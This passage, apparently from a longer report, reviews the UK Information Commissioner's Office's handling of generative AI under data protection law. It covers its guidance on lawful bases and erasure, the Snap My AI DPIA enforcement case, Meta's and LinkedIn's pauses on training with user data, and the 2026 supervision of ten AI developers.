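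Civil society groups wanted the ICO to require developers to retrain any model that can't respect people's rights. The ICO said only that processing without effective tools for handling requests to exercise these rights "may be unlawful", depending on the lawful basis. The problem was still unresolved in October 2026, according to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026). The ICO said it expected privacy technology and other safeguards to keep improving, as quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*.

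Waiting for better techniques is riskier when a developer has published its model for anyone to download, because the developer can't recall the copies on other people's computers or add a filter to them. The DRCF's *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* advises developers to consider this loss of control before releasing a model openly, but neither endorses nor opposes open release.

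### Almond's warning of December 2024

Almond introduced the consultation response in a blog post dated 12 December, *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (ICO, 2024). He reported "a serious lack of transparency", especially about training data, which he said was damaging public trust in AI. He told developers to start explaining how they used people's information. Otherwise, it would be hard for people to exercise their rights and for developers to rely on legitimate interests as a lawful basis. Since the ICO had ruled out the other five lawful bases, a developer that stayed secretive risked having none.

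He again offered the ICO's advice services, but ended with a warning: "We will now focus our attention on organisations that are not doing enough." He named no company and set no deadline.

Almond also said that the response gave developers "clarity and certainty". It did so on some points, such as who counts as a controller and whether accidental collection is an excuse. Its answers on whether scraping is necessary, how to handle sensitive data and how to erase someone from a model mostly set out what developers would have to prove.

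### Where the guidance stands in late 2026

The ICO promised in December 2024 to update its main AI guidance once Parliament had passed the data bill. Osborne Clarke's *ICO updates its views on using personal data in generative AI* (2025) described the ICO's response as interim guidance. The bill became law in 2025, but the ICO has been slow to issue the new guidance.

Guidance on automated decisions, the subject of the eighth question, has progressed fastest. The ICO (2026) consulted on a draft from 31 March to 29 May. The guidance will not be binding and does not cover scraping or erasure.

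The statutory code, which will cover both AI and automated decision-making, will carry more weight. Regulations requiring the regulator to prepare it came into force on 12 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. It was still in preparation in August, when Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) advised companies to start assessing their systems without waiting for it.

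On 8 October the Information Commission published expectations for generative AI developers. Jameson lists the topics as transparency, lawful basis, individual rights, personal data in models and special category data. Poireault reported that developers must identify a lawful basis, be meaningfully open, let people exercise their rights and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. Almond's eight questions in 2023 already included the first three of these requirements.

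These expectations are the ICO's most recent account of what developers must do, but they are not the planned statutory code. On 13 November, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on AI in online advertising, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" and listed the code as future work. So none of the December 2024 positions, including those on scraping and erasure, is yet in a statutory code.

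## What happened when the ICO pressed AI companies?

While Almond was executive director, the ICO pressed Snap over a chatbot, and Meta and LinkedIn over using people's data to train AI models. Each company made changes and then went ahead. The ICO used its formal powers only against Snap. In October 2026, a year after Almond left, the Information Commission announced changes at ten AI developers.

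| Case | Concern | Main tool | Change obtained | Did the processing go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snap, 2023–24 | Poor risk assessment for a chatbot popular with teenagers | Information notices and a preliminary enforcement notice | A much fuller assessment | Yes, the ICO never ordered Snap to stop |
| Meta, 2024 | Training on Facebook and Instagram data | Informal request | Simpler way to object and more time to do it | Yes, after a three-month pause |
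| LinkedIn, 2024–25 | Training on members' data | Informal engagement | Clearer information, simpler opt-out and more time to use it | Yes, after a year's suspension |
| Ten developers, 2025–26 | Personal data in the training of large models | Supervision programme | Clearer information, stronger rights and tougher checks, some of them only promised | The regulator announced no halt |

### Snap's chatbot

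Snap began considering a generative AI feature for its messaging app, Snapchat, in January 2023. The result was My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Snap launched it for paying subscribers on 27 February and for all UK users on 19 April, according to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024). Between those two launches, more than a third of its daily users were aged 13 to 17.

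Snap had asked the ICO for a meeting in March and put My AI on the draft agenda, but the two did not meet until 20 April, the day after its full launch. The ICO then asked Snap to answer the eight questions in Almond's blog post, which was less than three weeks old. In May it also asked for Snap's DPIA. Snap called the DPIA a "live document" and declined to share it, offering to answer the eight questions first.

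After an informal request failed to produce every version of Snap's data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the ICO issued an information notice on 19 May that legally required Snap to hand them over. Snap sent the latest version, then three earlier ones with parts blacked out, and finally complete copies on 5 June, 17 days after the notice. Boardman, in *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*, points out that a company has very little room to withhold information once it receives such a notice.

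The ICO found Snap's assessments cursory. Snap had rated the likelihood and severity of each risk in single words, such as "probable" or "significant", without giving reasons. In the first two assessments, it acknowledged that the risks were worse for teenagers but listed no extra protection for them. In all four, it recorded a high remaining risk to teenagers and marked it as "accepted". A remaining risk that high should have triggered Snap's duty to consult the ICO first, but Snap had not done so.

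The ICO opened an investigation on 23 June and issued a preliminary enforcement notice on 6 October. It proposed to stop Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until the company produced a new DPIA and the ICO confirmed in writing that it complied with the law. In effect, Snap would have had to switch the chatbot off in the UK.

Snap replied in writing on 3 November, sent a fifth DPIA on 22 November and argued its case at a hearing on 14 December. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that Snap had judged the remaining risk to teenagers to be medium, and that the DPIA had recorded this incorrectly. This defence was awkward because Snap could show that it had no duty to consult only by admitting that nobody on its team had noticed the mistake. The ICO remarked that such an important error had appeared four times in what Snap called a "careful, thorough and rigorous" process,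 but it accepted the explanation.

### What the fifth assessment added

The new DPIA traced users' data step by step, including what Snap sent to OpenAI to generate answers and to Microsoft to supply advertisements. It gave the number of users and how long Snap kept each kind of data. For example, Snap kept written chats until the user deleted them or closed the account.

It also assessed seven risks in detail. One was that teenagers might tell the chatbot too much or rely on it for emotional support, and become isolated or lonely. For each risk, Snap explained its safeguards, how far they helped, and which alternatives it had rejected. It checked My AI against all 15 principles of the ICO's design code for children's services.

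Boardman notes that the safeguards for teenagers included content filters, notices written for their age group, parental controls and measures to discourage using My AI for homework. Some of these may have existed before the investigation. Snap also restored a warning against sharing confidential or sensitive information, which it had removed during the chatbot's rollout.

On 21 May 2024 the ICO decided that the fifth DPIA complied with the law, so it had no grounds for an enforcement notice. The ICO did not examine whether Snap had a valid lawful basis, whether it kept data for too long, or whether My AI complied with data protection law more generally.

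The ICO also did not judge whether Snap's conclusions were right. Snap had argued that people would probably be more cautious with My AI than with a search engine, although the ICO had evidence that users were sharing sensitive information with the chatbot. The ICO accepted only that Snap had considered the question. It cited a High Court ruling that organisations must exercise reasonable judgment after reasonable enquiry. A DPIA can therefore meet the legal standard even if its reassuring conclusions later prove wrong.

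My AI had run for almost nine months before Snap completed a DPIA that satisfied the regulator, though the law requires one before processing starts. Boardman notes that fines and reprimands for past conduct are separate from an enforcement notice. The ICO announced neither a fine nor a reprimand when it closed the case.

Almond nevertheless described the investigation as "a warning shot for industry" in the ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024). He wanted companies to assess and reduce risks before releasing products, and said the ICO would use all its powers, including fines. The case showed that the ICO would demand internal documents and threaten to stop a popular product within months of its launch. But it also showed other companies that they could launch first, fix the assessment later and keep the product without paying a fine.

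### Meta pauses, then resumes

In May 2024 Meta announced that it would use people's data to develop AI and rely on legitimate interests as its lawful basis, according to Open Rights Group's *ICO fails UK Meta users*. Meta paused the plan on 14 June. Almond said the same day, in the ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024), that Meta had "responded to our request to pause and review" the plan.

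Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, credited complaints that the privacy group None of Your Business had filed in 11 EU countries. Meta was under pressure in the UK and the EU at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the ICO's request achieved by itself.

On 13 September Meta said it would resume in the UK. Almond confirmed that Meta had made it simpler for users to object and given them longer to do so, according to the ICO (2024). But he added that the ICO "has not provided regulatory approval for the processing", and that Meta was responsible for ensuring and demonstrating that it complied.

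Meta did not need the ICO's approval, so the lack of it did not make the training unlawful or require Meta to stop. The ICO would have needed to issue an enforcement notice to force a stop. Almond's statement made clear that Meta could not claim the regulator had cleared its plans, and it left the ICO free to investigate later. It did not settle whether Meta's interests outweighed those of its users.

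In practice, the ICO may also have made later enforcement harder. It had asked Meta to pause, welcomed its changes and let it resume. If the ICO later argued that the whole plan had been unlawful from the start, Meta would surely ask why the ICO had not said so in September 2024.

### The complaint from Open Rights Group

Open Rights Group had complained to the ICO in July on behalf of five Meta users. It asked for a full investigation and a binding order to stop Meta training AI on the data of more than 50 million people in the UK without their opt-in consent. When Meta resumed the plan, the group said it now covered users' comments as well as posts, images and videos. Mariano delli Santi, the group's legal and policy officer and one of the complainants, called a simpler opt-out "an inadequate response".

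With an opt-out, users have to hear about the plan, find the form and send it before training starts. Someone who rarely opens Facebook may have years of family photographs there and never see the notice. Objecting later is less useful because erasure is difficult, and Open Rights Group complained that Meta had said nothing about deleting data after training. If Meta had to ask for consent, it could not use the data of anyone who did not reply.

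The ICO's reasons for ruling out consent as a basis for web scraping apply only partly to Meta, which can ask its own users for consent when they log in. Withdrawing consent after training would still be a problem.

Meta argued that legitimate interests was a sufficient lawful basis. According to Open Rights Group, the company said it was resuming after engaging "positively" in the UK. Meta gave its users a notice and a way to object, which is more than most people get when a developer scrapes their words from the web. That supports Meta's case under the balancing test, but it does not show that the notice reached enough people.

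The ICO's head of public affairs replied by letter on 25 September. In *ICO response to ORG complaint against Meta and AI*, O'Callaghan (2024) wrote that the office had noted the complaint, and repeated that it had not approved the processing. He added that Meta would use only adults' data. He said the ICO was "confident in our ongoing regulatory approach" because of the changes Meta had made, and offered a meeting. This was a weak answer to people who had asked the regulator to use a specific legal power, because he did not explain why the ICO had decided against a binding order or why an opt-out was enough.

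Open Rights Group has since criticised the regulator more broadly. Its *Reset the ICO* campaign claims that in 2024 the ICO took "regulatory action" in just one of the 25,582 complaints it received. The ICO's own record for 2024/25 shows no UK GDPR enforcement notices, which is consistent with that claim, but the record covers a different period and doesn't confirm the figure. The campaign page doesn't define "regulatory action", though the term presumably excludes informal results such as the changes at Meta. The figure therefore reflects how rarely the ICO used formal measures more than how often companies changed what they did.

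### LinkedIn's year-long suspension

The ICO was already asking LinkedIn about generative AI in June 2024. Its staff met the company, and in an email on 18 June, *ICO/LinkedIn follow up*, Steele (2024) requested the DPIAs for the AI features in LinkedIn's Premium and Enterprise products. She also asked what information users saw, and gave LinkedIn ten days to reply. The ICO published the email with redactions, and the visible text does not mention training models on members' data, so it is not evidence that the regulator knew about the training in June.

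On 20 September 2024, Almond welcomed LinkedIn's confirmation that it had suspended training generative AI models on UK users' information, according to the ICO's *Our statement on changes to LinkedIn AI data policy* (2024). The word "suspended" suggests that LinkedIn had already begun this training, whereas Meta had paused a plan to train. Almond did not say what would happen to any model that LinkedIn had already trained on this data.

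The suspension lasted until September 2025, when LinkedIn decided to resume. Almond had left by then, and an unnamed spokesperson announced the decision on 23 September. LinkedIn had improved its information for users, made it simpler to opt out and given people longer to do so. Meta had made much the same changes, but had resumed after only three months.

The spokesperson said the ICO's assessment relied on the information it had at the time, and that LinkedIn had to make sure it kept complying. The spokesperson did not repeat Almond's line about regulatory approval. The statement came a little closer to endorsing the plan than Almond's words about Meta did, but it still left the legal responsibility with the company.

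In January 2026, the ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) credited the regulator's engagement for changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and said that an estimated 18 million AI users in the UK would benefit. This figure is an estimate of how many people use AI, so it does not show how many of them read the new notices or kept their data out of a model. The number of people who objected would be a better measure, but the ICO did not give it in its statements on Meta and LinkedIn.

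### Ten developers, and the one left out

In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise developers of foundation models. Stan reports that it chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. On 8 October 2026 the Information Commission announced that 10 of them had made changes or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

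According to DIGIT, the companies agreed to explain more clearly how they use personal data, give people better ways to exercise their rights, and assess their own safeguards more rigorously. This is a broader result than the ICO got from Meta or LinkedIn, and it covers most of the best-known developers. But Stan and Poireault describe the commitments collectively, without saying which company promised what or which changes were already in place, so users cannot tell whether a particular company has kept its commitments.

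The regulator said it was monitoring the companies' progress. It would keep working with developers that engaged constructively, but would intervene if any exposed people to avoidable harm or went ahead without adequate safeguards. Poireault mentions no deadline or independent audit.

The commitments do not amount to full compliance with the law, even if all ten companies keep them. Heaton notes that erasure from trained models is still unresolved, and Jameson calls the use of sensitive data "a known problem without a solution".

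The regulator's next priorities include chatbots that adapt to their users, such as those for role-play and companionship. Snap's fifth DPIA already identified loneliness and emotional reliance as risks for teenagers, so the regulator has at least one detailed assessment to compare with those of newer products.

The eleventh company was Elon Musk's xAI. The ICO paused its supervision of xAI after opening a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok. The investigation, which was still under way in October 2026, also covers X Internet Unlimited Company. It concerns the use of personal data and Grok's potential to produce harmful sexualised images and videos. The ICO said it was in close contact with Ofcom and would examine the companies' legal bases, technical design choices and safeguards. It may therefore have to decide whether a chatbot's lawful basis is valid, which it did not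 examine in Snap's case.
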